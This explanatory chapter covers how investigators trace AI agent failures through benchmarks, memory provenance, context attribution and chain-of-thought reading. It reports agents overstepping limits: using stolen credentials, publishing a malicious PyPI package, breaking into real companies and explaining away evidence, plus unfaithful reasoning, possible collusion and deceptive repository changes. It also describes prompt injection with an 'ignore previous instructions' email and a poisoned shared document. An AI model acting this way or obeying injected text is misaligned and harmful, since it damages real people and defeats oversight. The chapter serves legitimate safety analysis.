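| Who&When, long runs | 58 runs, about 29 steps each | the exact step | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| TRAIL, research tasks | 117 traces | share of marked error locations found | 77% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| | | location and kind of error | 44% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
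| TRAIL, programming tasks | 31 traces | share of marked error locations found | 57% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| | | location and kind of error | 10% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

When the Who&When benchmark came out, models named the right step in about 26% of the short runs and 9% of the long ones. They have improved a lot since then, but they still miss about half the time or more. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which named the right step in 45% to 50% of the short runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. Naming the responsible agent is easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long runs.

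Small differences between models mean very little here. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to have scored only 28 of the 58 runs. If so, Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Claude Opus 5, 39% to 36%, is a difference of one run.

Scores from different papers can also measure different things. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) report location accuracies of 82% and 86% on TRAIL with the older GPT-5.4. They work for Deepchecks and were testing the company's own framework. They measure the share of the system's reports that matched a marked error, whereas Sanayei and colleagues measure the share of marked errors that the system found. On a trace with six errors, about the average for TRAIL, a system that reported one of them and nothing else would score 100% on the first measure and 17%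 on the second.

The two papers agree that reading a trace in pieces helps. In Madvil and colleagues' tests on the research tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 29% for location when it read the whole trace at once and 82% when the framework had it judge one span at a time. Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with TRAIL's own single-pass method, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both. Sauron found 73% of the error locations at about $5.70 per trace, while the single-pass method found 55% at about $2.70.

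More complete records also help. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes what each agent read, which many earlier benchmarks left out. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), the full traces improved results by up to 76.5%.

All these scores depend on the labels. *FALAT* (2026) defines a decisive error as one "whose correction would recover the final outcome", but an annotator who only reads the log has to guess whether a correction would have done so. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this by replaying runs of agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. They looked for the earliest action after which the correct series of actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such an action. In most of the others, the agent had stopped or passed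 the customer to a human while success was still possible.

For those failures, the label goes by convention on the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore suggest reporting a method's lift,

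$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\mathrm{pos}},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(f)$ is the method's accuracy and $A_{\mathrm{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best rule that looks only at position. If a model scores 80% where "always the last step" scores 78%, it has gained two points by reading the runs. Several published systems keep a clear lead after this correction on other benchmarks, but the methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested on give-up failures gained nothing.

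*Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor with 12,326 failed runs, avoids the labelling problem by creating the failures. Its software replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then injects a fault, so the correct label is known in advance. *CodeTracer* (2026) covers programming agents, with incorrect steps marked in about 3,320 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored only 16% on it without special tools, but newer models would probably do better.

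Even a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't answer the manager's question, which is what led the model to pay out £480. The manager already knows that the payout was the step that went wrong.

### METR's analysis agents

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was a much harder test of this kind of reading. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, often managing large trees of sub-agents. They looked for patterns and picked out a small number of excerpts for people to check. METR used roughly $400,000 in free API credits, or about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts.

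The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. METR found the reports hard to follow and says they often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the excerpts made little sense without much of the surrounding context, so the investigators had to rely substantially on the agents' judgment.

Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made an early draft of a figure. Another reported several nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Transluce warns Docent's users that a language model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference whether or not there is one.

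METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocuous description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the episode, and that agent suggested the first account may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have too. METR worries that its anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents, or make them look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Checking citations wouldn't necessarily fix this, since an analysis agent can cite real events and still describe them too charitably.

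GPT-5.6 Sol might also have deceived METR. It was the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR thought that reading the transcripts might make it more inclined to collude with them. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

METR believes that better prompts could reduce many of these problems, and that a reasonable human researcher with enough time wouldn't have made most of the errors. But it says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. That seems right. The investigators had six days on site, and if the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading at 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

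### Checking an answer

The easiest check is to open every citation and see whether the passage supports the whole sentence, including any causal claim. Sauron automates part of this. Before a claim can count towards a verdict, a separate model call checks it against only the passage it cites, without the argument that led to it. When Sanayei and colleagues removed this checker, the system's F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) fell from 0.96 to 0.93, and its cost fell by about a third. So the checker helps modestly, at least with a strong model, but it can't help with evidence that the system never opened.

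To find that evidence, the manager has to look for cases that don't fit. If the manager suspects that the note caused the refund, the useful transcripts are those in which the agent had a waiver note and still declined, or had no note and paid. Transluce advises users to ask a model for data instead of asking it to confirm a hypothesis. Here, the model would record the same facts about each request (the order's age, the customer's history, any note, the result), and the manager would compare them. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* similarly recommends reading some transcripts by hand first, then narrowing a broad question to concrete signs that software can look for.

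A second model can reread the transcripts, preferably one that comes from another company and hasn't been given the first model's summary. METR's second opinion on the malicious change came from the same model as the first and was even more lenient. Zhao and colleagues point out that using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence either, because models may share preferences. *Verifying the Verifiers* found one shared tendency in a study of failed programming runs, where weaker models too often attributed the agent's own failures to defective tasks. Agreement between two models is therefore only mild reassurance, but disagreement is a good reason to read the transcript.

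None of these checks gives a miss rate, because measuring one requires planted cases with known answers. Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with a clean version and one containing a planted fault. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. A simpler judge given the full trace caught 84%, with false alarms on 13%.

The shop could do the same on a smaller scale by adding a waiver note to copies of 20 transcripts and seeing how many the query layer finds. Even if it found all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$.

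False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a fault and the query layer performs as well as Sauron did. It will flag 97 of the 100 faulty runs and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. Naagarajan and Streif reach a similar conclusion about their own detector and recommend using it to decide which runs people should read first.

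Planted cases test a search only on the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant, and crude planted faults are easier to find than real ones. The best cases to add are copies of real incidents that an earlier search missed, such as the fourth incident in Anthropic's transcripts.

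## Tracing the trigger of an action and the changes in memory

The manager might ask what triggered the refund. The customer's latest message started the run, but many customers with late orders send similar messages and the agent usually declines, so something else in the context probably led the agent to grant this one.

### What started the run and what changed the action

A harness can start a run because a person sent a message, a timer went off, another agent sent a request, or a webhook arrived (an automatic message from another program, for example to report a failed delivery). The harness can log this trigger in a single attribute. Finding the input that led to a later action is harder, because it can be anywhere in the context.

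*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had email, chat, persistent files and scheduled jobs. One user persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" and keep it in an online document. The user later added "holidays" to the document that came with instructions. Ash then tried to shut down other agents, removed users from the chat server and passed the document on.

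An investigator who looked only at the event that started Ash's run would have missed the edit. Comparing Ash's stored notes from before and after might not have helped either, because a note that holds only a link stays the same when somebody changes the linked page. The harness has to save the text that the agent fetched so that investigators can detect such changes.

### Following the refund backwards

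The manager can start from the payment and work back, one record at a time.

| Starting from | The manager opens | And finds |
|---|---|---|
| the £480 payment at 14:02:16 | the spans just before it | the model call that asked for the payment |
| that model call | the context exactly as sent | the 30-day limit, the customer's message, the note and the account record |
| the note | the memory search at 14:02:07 | the ID of the stored entry |
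| the stored entry | the write event with the same ID | the session, 12 days earlier, in which the agent wrote it |
| the write event | the context at that step | the email in which the customer asked for a waiver |

Most of these steps are simple lookups, because an ID or a timestamp connects one record to the next. Linking the note to the email takes some judgment. The email was in the context when the agent wrote the note, and their wording is similar, but the same context could also have held a message from a supervisor who approved the waiver. The manager should read the whole context before blaming the email.

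At the second step, the manager also chose which of four relevant items in the context to trace, following the note because it looked suspicious. Tracing the account record instead would have led to nine years of ordinary orders, a trail just as well documented. Tracking provenance in this way gives no basis for choosing between the two trails.

Once the manager has reached the email, it's worth tracing forwards from it, because the same session may have produced other notes and other runs may have read the note in question. If the agent has given this customer three more late refunds, the shop will want to know before it deletes the note.

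### Scoring the pieces of the context

Context attribution tries to narrow down which piece mattered. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines it as giving each unit of the context a score for how much it contributed to a particular response. The simplest method is to leave out one unit at a time. If $C$ is the full context, $c_i$ one unit of it and $Y$ the response, the score is

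$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus c_i).$$

When the probabilities aren't available, a tester can run the model several times and count how often the answer changes. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives an example about how long two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle. The model usually answered 1 hour. Removing the instruction to convert units changed all five sampled answers, mostly to 60, while removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one changed none of them.

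Removing the puzzle's size and the people's speeds changed only one answer in five, even though the problem can't be solved without them. The model guessed a small number of hours instead, and its most common guess happened to match the original answer. So a low score doesn't prove that a piece of context was irrelevant.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, apply attribution to agents. One of their examples is close to the shop's problem: a customer asks for an update on a late delivery, and the agent issues a refund because its memory contains earlier refunds that earned high ratings. Their method reveals the run to the model one component at a time (a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory) and measures how likely the final action $a$ has become after each one. The gain from component $i$ is

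$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_{\le i}) - \log p(a \mid C_{\le i-1}).$$

The method then scores each sentence in the components with the largest gains by adding two numbers. "Drop" is how much less likely the action becomes without the sentence, and "hold" compares the action's likelihood given that sentence alone with its likelihood given the whole context up to that component.

In the refund example, suppose the chance of payment is 2% with neither the note nor the account record, 90% with either one alone, and 92% with both. The agent read the note first, so the note gets a gain of $\log(0.90/0.02) \approx 3.8$ and the account record gets $\log(0.92/0.90) \approx 0.02$. If the agent had looked up the account first, the scores would be swapped. Leaving out one item at a time from the full context gives both of them 0.02, which makes both look irrelevant. Hold does better here, because either item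 alone scores about $-0.02$, while an irrelevant sentence that leaves the chance at 2% scores $-3.8$.

Different methods can rank the same two items differently for the same model, so the manager should find out which method produced a ranking before relying on it.

Qian and colleagues tested their method on eight runs they had constructed with Llama-3.1-70B, an older open-weight model. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leaving out one sentence at a time. These figures are 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference seems to come from two cases.

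The annotators also judged by reading. If something that looked irrelevant had influenced the model, a method that correctly identified it would have scored lower. The 94% therefore measures agreement with human readers, who could be wrong for the same reason as the manager.

Text that only passed on an earlier influence can also score highly. In one of the eight runs, an agent that was supposed to encourage frugality recommended a $1,000 chair after the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. The user's report scored highest, but the agent's own later message about the laptop also scored highly. If the refund agent had written "I'll honour the waiver" just before paying, that sentence would probably have scored highest, and the manager would still have to ask what led the agent to write it.

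#### Attribution that depends on the question

Qian and colleagues' method needs the probabilities the acting model gave its actions, which a company using a model through a provider often can't get. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses small open-weight models to read the run instead. The auditor can also choose which part of the action to explain. For example, when an airline agent cancels a booking, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation are the basis for cancelling, but the booking number came from the customer's first request. In the refund example, "Which rule allowed this?" should lead to the note, and "Where did the £480 come from?" should lead to the account record.

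The method takes the real action and writes an alternative that lacks the part in question, such as going ahead without committing to a particular amount. A small model reads the history and chooses between the two. Let $J$ be the strength of its preference for the real action. Each token $i$ in the history then gets the score

$$w_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1 \, e^{R_i/\tau}.$$

The first factor measures how much a tiny change in $e_i$, the numbers that represent the token, would shift the preference. $R_i$ measures how close the token is in meaning to the auditor's question, and $\tau$ sets the balance between the two. The software adds up the scores within each step of the run, corrects for length, and ranks the steps. If three small models agree on the top step, the software selects it; otherwise, another language model picks from their leading candidates.

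Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions and used 1,041 of them for the main test. Their system named the correct source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tried, managed 60.4% when they simply gave it the run and the question. (Newer models would probably do better.)

The ranking changes with the question. When the researchers kept the run and the action the same but asked about a different aspect, the original source fell in the ranking and the source for the new question rose. This makes the tool useful for auditors, who often need to know which policy or document an action was based on even when nothing has gone wrong.

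Some of the small models found the annotated sources better than the acting model itself did, although they were worse at predicting its actions. This would be strange if the benchmark measured what caused the acting model's actions, but it makes sense if the benchmark measures which passage a careful auditor would cite. Liu and colleagues state explicitly that the recovered chains "do not establish causal mechanisms within the acting model".

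A high attribution score is therefore a lead that an investigator still has to test. In a context of 200,000 tokens, the scores can narrow the search to a few passages, and the investigator can then replay the step with the most likely passage changed.

### Instructions hidden in tool results

Agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write, including web pages, emails, shared documents and database entries. Any of it may contain instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The event that started the run usually looks harmless. In another of Qian and colleagues' cases, a user asks an assistant to read an email about a project. The email contains text telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send a private address to an outsider, and the agent does so.

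An investigator should suspect an injection when an action doesn't serve the user's request and an earlier tool result contains text that seems to address the agent. In the email case, attribution picked out the email among the components and scored the hidden instruction far higher than the sentences around it. This was an easy case, though, because the instruction was blatant and the agent acted on it immediately.

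The refund is harder because the text went through the memory store. A log that recorded only the note's author, the agent itself, would make the waiver look trustworthy. (The customer may have meant no harm. An ordinary request for an exception can have the same effect as an attack if the agent saves it as a rule.)

*MemLineage* (2026) proposes a defence for this situation. Each memory entry records its writer, fingerprints of the source data and of the context at the time of writing, a trust level, and links to the entries it was derived from. Before a sensitive tool call, the software follows these links back from the entries that justify the call. It refuses the call if it finds that an outside source influenced any of those entries strongly enough.

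At the shop, this could have held the refund until somebody looked at the email. It might also hold up a lot of legitimate work, because most of what a customer-service agent remembers comes from customers. The shop would have to decide which actions count as sensitive and how strong an outside influence it will tolerate. Even without any blocking, the manager could use the links to follow the whole trail from the note to the email in one query.

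### Tracing messages between agents

When agents write to each other, the input that triggered one agent's action may be another agent's output. In the Hugging Face attack, the harness started each agent to solve an ExploitGym task, and no human asked them to attack the company. To explain why a particular agent joined in, investigators had to learn which messages it had read and who had written them.

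METR had good records when it checked 100 random messages, and an analysis agent found the exact tool call that had written 93 of them. For six others, it identified the likely writer but not the action, sometimes because a reset of the writer's container had wiped that part of the transcript. After a reset, one agent saw its own messages on the board and reasoned that it didn't remember sending them. A background script wrote another message hours after the agent had started the script, so no step in the transcript corresponded to the moment of writing.

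Finding the readers took more judgment. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts, pick out the most important messages each agent read or wrote, and match the reads to the writes. The model also scored each read from 1 to 5 by how much the reader changed what it was doing. METR squared these scores for some of its charts, so a message that completely redirected an agent counted 25 times as much as one that barely affected it. The scores help separate influential messages from noise, but they come from a language model's reading of the transcript, so they have the same weakness as any causal explanation that a query layer writes.

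METR used this kind of tracing to find how the attack began. On 9 July, the agent that had founded the message board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next day, an agent called 38148c took up the search and found two that worked. The day after that, it discovered how to make a Hugging Face server return unrelated data. METR thinks a third agent, MARB051, had assigned 38148c the search, because 38148c reasoned that it had to report to "MARB" immediately. METR added this episode after leaving OpenAI's premises, so it couldn't look for the actual assignment.

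One of the main organisers, PHASEONE, sent hundreds of assignments, which METR estimates made up about 10% of all assignments on the board while PHASEONE was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on, so it also reached agents that PHASEONE hadn't messaged directly. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

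This figure counts assignments received, and an agent could ignore one or do something else with it. Still, someone who read only one of those nine transcripts would have seen a request from a peer and might have stopped there. A company that runs several agents can make this tracing much cheaper by labeling every message with its own ID, the ID of the run that sent it, and the ID of the message that prompted it. A database query can then show whether one request descended from another, without the company paying for a model to reconstruct the answer.

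### Four things people call an agent's memory

When someone says that an agent "learned" or "forgot" something, they could be talking about any of these:

| What changed | When it changes | How an investigator can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| The context | at every step | compare the prompts sent at two steps |
| A compaction summary | when the context fills up | compare the summary with the text it replaced |
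| A stored note | when the agent, another program or a person writes to the store | compare versions of the entry |
| The model itself | when someone trains it further or replaces it | compare version numbers, then compare behaviour |

A change in the memory store is enough to make the refund agent behave differently on day 71 than on day 59. If the model's version is the same, its weights are the same, so the agent hasn't been retrained. Deleting the note would remove the waiver completely, unless the agent had copied it somewhere else. A habit from training is much harder to find and remove because it isn't written in a note that someone could delete.

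Compaction summaries are easy to miss because they look like part of the conversation. They can also change what an agent later reports about its own actions.

According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, summarising usually destroys provenance first. It merges many episodes, each with a known source, into one statement with no source. Suppose the shop's agent had merged five notes about this customer into "Valued customer, flexible on refunds". A reader couldn't tell that the part about refunds came from a single email by the person who benefited.

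### Keeping a history of the memory store

Software can keep a history of an agent's notes, as engineers have done with code for decades. It adds a new version of an entry instead of overwriting the old one, and records who wrote it, when, and from what. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, recommends that each write also include the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the text and a level of confidence. It also advises keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions separate. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) goes further by linking the memory to the user's original intent, the planning step, the tool call that produced the content and the permission under which the agent wrote it.

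For the refund, the write event might look like this:

```text
entry:      note-5512, version 1
written:    12 days before the refund, run 88213, step 6
author:     refunds agent
operation:  inferred from a message
source:     email-30417, from the customer
old text:   (none)
new text:   Waive the limit for this customer
```

The manager can learn more by comparing the note with the email it came from than by comparing new text with old, as programmers do, because the note has no earlier version. If the email asked, "Could you waive the limit for me?", the agent turned a question into an order and left out who was asking. "The customer has asked us to waive the limit" would have been accurate, and a later run would have been less likely to read it as policy.

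The author field can also be misleading if it records a display name. In another of Shapira's cases, someone changed their display name to match Ash's owner's and opened a new chat channel. Ash accepted the false identity and overwrote all of its own workspace files on request. A log that recorded the display name would have attributed the changes to the owner, while an account ID would have shown that someone else requested them.

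#### What the agent could read at a given time

With a complete history, the manager can rebuild the memory store as it was at any time $t$. If $M_0$ is the store at the start and $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the writes and deletions up to $t$, then

$$M(t) = w_k(\dots w_2(w_1(M_0))).$$

Replaying years of writes can be slow, so *ChronoMem* (2026) combines an append-only log with occasional snapshots of the whole memory. An operator can return the agent to an earlier version of its memory, and the agent then reads only what was stored at that point. An investigator can use the same feature to restore the memory as it was at 14:02 on the day of the refund.

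$M(t)$ is everything in the store, which is normally far more than the agent saw. To narrow it down, the manager first removes the entries the agent had no permission to read, which leaves a list of what it could read. That list should also include documents the agent could have fetched through a link, in the version that was online at the time. The manager then checks the retrieval log to see which entries the search returned. The harness may have cut some of those to save space, so the manager checks the saved context to see which ones reached the model.

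The retrieval log should include the query, the results with their ranks, and the cut-off, because running the same search again can't replace this record if the notes or the search software may have changed. If the harness loads the top five notes and the waiver ranked sixth, the manager can rule out the waiver for that run.

*Always-On Agents* points out that a log designed so that nobody can alter past entries makes it hard to honour a request to delete personal data, and the survey found no settled solution. If the customer asks the shop to delete everything about them, the shop could delete the text and keep only the IDs, times and fingerprints, which would still show which runs had read the note.

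#### Whether a note follows from its sources

A source field is only useful if it's right. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 notes that language models had written from long conversations. They first checked each note against the passages that the writing model had cited, then added up to 12 more passages from earlier in the same history. About 60% of the notes that looked unsupported at first turned out to have support elsewhere. But 17% to 21% of all the notes, depending on the dataset, still went beyond anything in the evidence. (Liu and Zhao relied on models for these labels too, with a further review where two assessments disagreed.)

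Notes can misreport what a user said even when every fact in them is true. If a user mentions a new job and a move to Boston, the note "the user moved to Boston because of the new job" adds a cause that the user may never have mentioned. A keyword search for "job" and "Boston" would find support for both facts but miss the added cause. Other notes record a plan as something that has already happened.

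Checking notes before they enter the store still lets many unsupported ones through. The three models that Liu and Zhao tested as checkers accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes. Giving the checkers more of the history helped them keep valid notes whose citations were incomplete, but it didn't reliably help them reject unsupported ones. An investigator shouldn't assume that a note is accurate because it passed such a check, or that the agent made it up because the citation doesn't support it. The rest of the earlier history may show whether the note is supported.

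### From stored to retrieved to used

A note in the store affects an action only if the harness retrieves it and the model then uses it. The retrieval log shows whether the harness retrieved the note, but it is harder to tell whether the model used it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with the memories of agents that learn from earlier tasks to test whether the agents used them. Some memories were full records of past runs, and others were short lessons drawn from those runs. The researchers shuffled the records, swapped them for records of unrelated tasks, or emptied them. They corrupted the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or filled the space with meaningless characters such as "%$#&". If an agent's results barely changed, they concluded that it hadn't really been using the content.

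The agents depended heavily on the full records, but on most tasks they did about as well with corrupted lessons as with intact ones. This held for small and large models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them made the agent worse at using websites, but replacing them with irrelevant text or nonsense made little difference. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text there, regardless of its content.

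An investigator who saw one of these lessons in the context just before a success could easily credit it wrongly. But the experiment mostly measured success rates, and a lesson could change how an agent does a task without changing whether it succeeds. The lessons were also fairly general advice, while "Waive the limit for this customer" is specific and applies directly to the decision, so the refund agent may well have followed it. The experiment shows only that the manager can't assume it did.

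Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, estimate the value of each retrieved memory by running the task again without it. If $R$ is 1 when the agent succeeds with all its memories and 0 when it fails, and $R^{-i}$ is the result without memory $i$, then the memory's credit is

$$A_i = R - R^{-i}.$$

A run with five memories needs five extra runs. Xu and colleagues use the results to train a model that predicts which memories will be helpful, and the random variation should largely average out over many tasks, but it doesn't in a single case. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without a memory, two runs will have different results $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time, so the memory would often appear to have helped or hurt when it had no effect. To measure the note's effect, the shop would need to run the refund many times with the note and many times without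 it.

### Notes that link back to their evidence

An agent could catch some bad notes itself if it could look up where they came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built a memory system called WikiTrace to test this. A language model receives the record and result of each past run, then writes up to three short lessons and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to the summary and to the full record, which stays unchanged.

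The agent receives all the lessons at the start of each new task. It is prompted to open the linked record when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed run. It opens records with ordinary file-reading tools, so every lookup can appear in the trace as a tool call.

Lee and colleagues compared this with an agent that got the same lessons without the links and an agent with no memory. They used eight sets of tasks, including household chores in a text-based world, crafting in Minecraft, customer service for a shop and everyday jobs in simulated apps. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with three trials for each set.

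| | Average score | Failures on tasks that the agent without memory usually solved |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (on running it again) |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The version with links had the highest average on every set of tasks and cost 1.17 times as much to run as the version without them. It also came first with a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the three sets the researchers tried, though by a smaller margin.

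The links may not explain all of the difference, because the agent without them also lacked the prompt that told it to question its lessons. In the text-based tasks, the WikiTrace agent did better even in runs where it never opened a past record, and in those runs it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from being more selective about lessons. But the advantage was largest, at 17 points, when an action had failed and the agent looked for a specific fact in a past run, which is where one would expect the records to help most.

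When rerun with nothing changed, the agent without memory failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved. So if an agent starts to fail a task after someone adds a note to its memory, the note may be the cause, but the agent might have failed without it.

To see how often memory contributed to failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare each failed run with a successful one and find where they diverged. The model traced 52% of the failures to a lesson that the agent had followed: in 70 cases the lesson was wrong, in 41 it didn't apply to the task, in 45 it was sound but misused, and in 28 the memory contained a better one. It found no link to any lesson in the other 171. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these labels describe the agents' stated reasoning and not what caused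 the failures.

If the waiver note had linked to the customer's email, the refund agent could have seen that the waiver was the customer's idea. It's less clear that the agent would have followed the link. WikiTrace's prompt asks for a check when two lessons conflict, but this note conflicted with the shop's standing instructions, and the payment went through without an error. The shop would need to add its own rule, such as requiring the agent to open the source of any note that makes an exception to policy. If the agent then paid anyway, the trace would at least show whether it had read the email first.

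## Reading the agent's written reasoning

A trace can show that the refund agent opened the customer's email before it paid, but not how the agent interpreted the email. To find that out, most people read the chain of thought, which is the closest thing in the record to a motive. The model writes it before acting, so it can't have been invented in response to a complaint. The text is also part of the model's input when it chooses its next action, and anybody can read it unless the provider returns only a summary.

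Suppose the refund agent wrote, "Customer for nine years, so I'll make an exception," and then paid. This sentence could mislead the manager in three ways, and the manager couldn't tell them apart from the words alone. It might be incomplete, if the waiver note also pushed the agent towards paying. It might be a rationalisation, if the agent was going to pay anyway and wrote down a respectable reason. Or it might state only the result, if the model did the weighing in its activations without writing any of it down.

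Researchers had found these problems before agents were common. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards certain answers, for instance by giving them sample questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models followed the pattern and justified their answers without mentioning it. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler to see whether the final answer depended on it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave hints to newer models trained to reason at length, and these models often used a hint without mentioning it. Most of this work used single questions with a planted clue, but in 2026 the problem also appeared in runs that lasted many hours and contained no planted clues.

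### Anthropic's first reading of its incidents

Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude's break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, relied heavily on what the models had written. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which meant breaking into a fictional company's machines to retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. The prompt wrongly said that internet access was unavailable and set no other limits on where the model could look.

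Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that something about the registry "smells like the REAL internet", and that publishing the package on the real one would be "NOT okay". Its later reasoning dismissed this concern, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. When security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

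An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It went looking for the target, used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, a fictional company. It came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead, copying user records and altering some. It stated openly in its reasoning that the users were real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it.

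In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had mostly mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped unprompted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew that reading in September. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. (Replays also suggested that the internal model's decision to stop had been lucky.)

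The two readings call for different fixes. If the models made an honest mistake about a badly configured test, correcting the configuration and the prompt would mostly solve the problem. If they tend to explain away evidence that would stop them, the same thing could happen in a correctly configured system. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest a problem in the model. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

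### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Much of the case against the July reading rests on comparing what Mythos 5 wrote during the incident with how fresh instances of the same model judged the evidence. Anthropic showed the fresh instances the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the run, and asked each instance whether the output looked like evidence of a real system or a simulated one. It then classified what Mythos 5 had written about the incoming evidence during the incident. It did the same for the internal model, but only for the period when that model was deliberating about whether the internet was real.

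| | Judged real when shown alone | Called real during the run | Called simulated during the run | Ambiguous or not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | about 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

So Mythos 5 was able to read most of this evidence as real. In the middle of its task, it almost never did.

The comparison has some weaknesses. People build these exercises to look realistic, so the outputs of a good simulation would often pass as real too if a model saw them one at a time. The fresh instances were also asked the question directly, while Mythos 5 was busy with something else, which may explain some of the 27%. The internal model's figures are fairer in this respect because it was working on exactly that question, and the gap is smaller but still large. Some of what it found did suggest a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies.

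The fresh instances also hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access. Someone who has read it can reasonably discount a few realistic details, but not any number of them. Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 that everything is simulated, and each realistic output is only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the outputs are independent, 26 of them are enough to make the real internet the more likely explanation, since $1.2^{26} \approx 114$.

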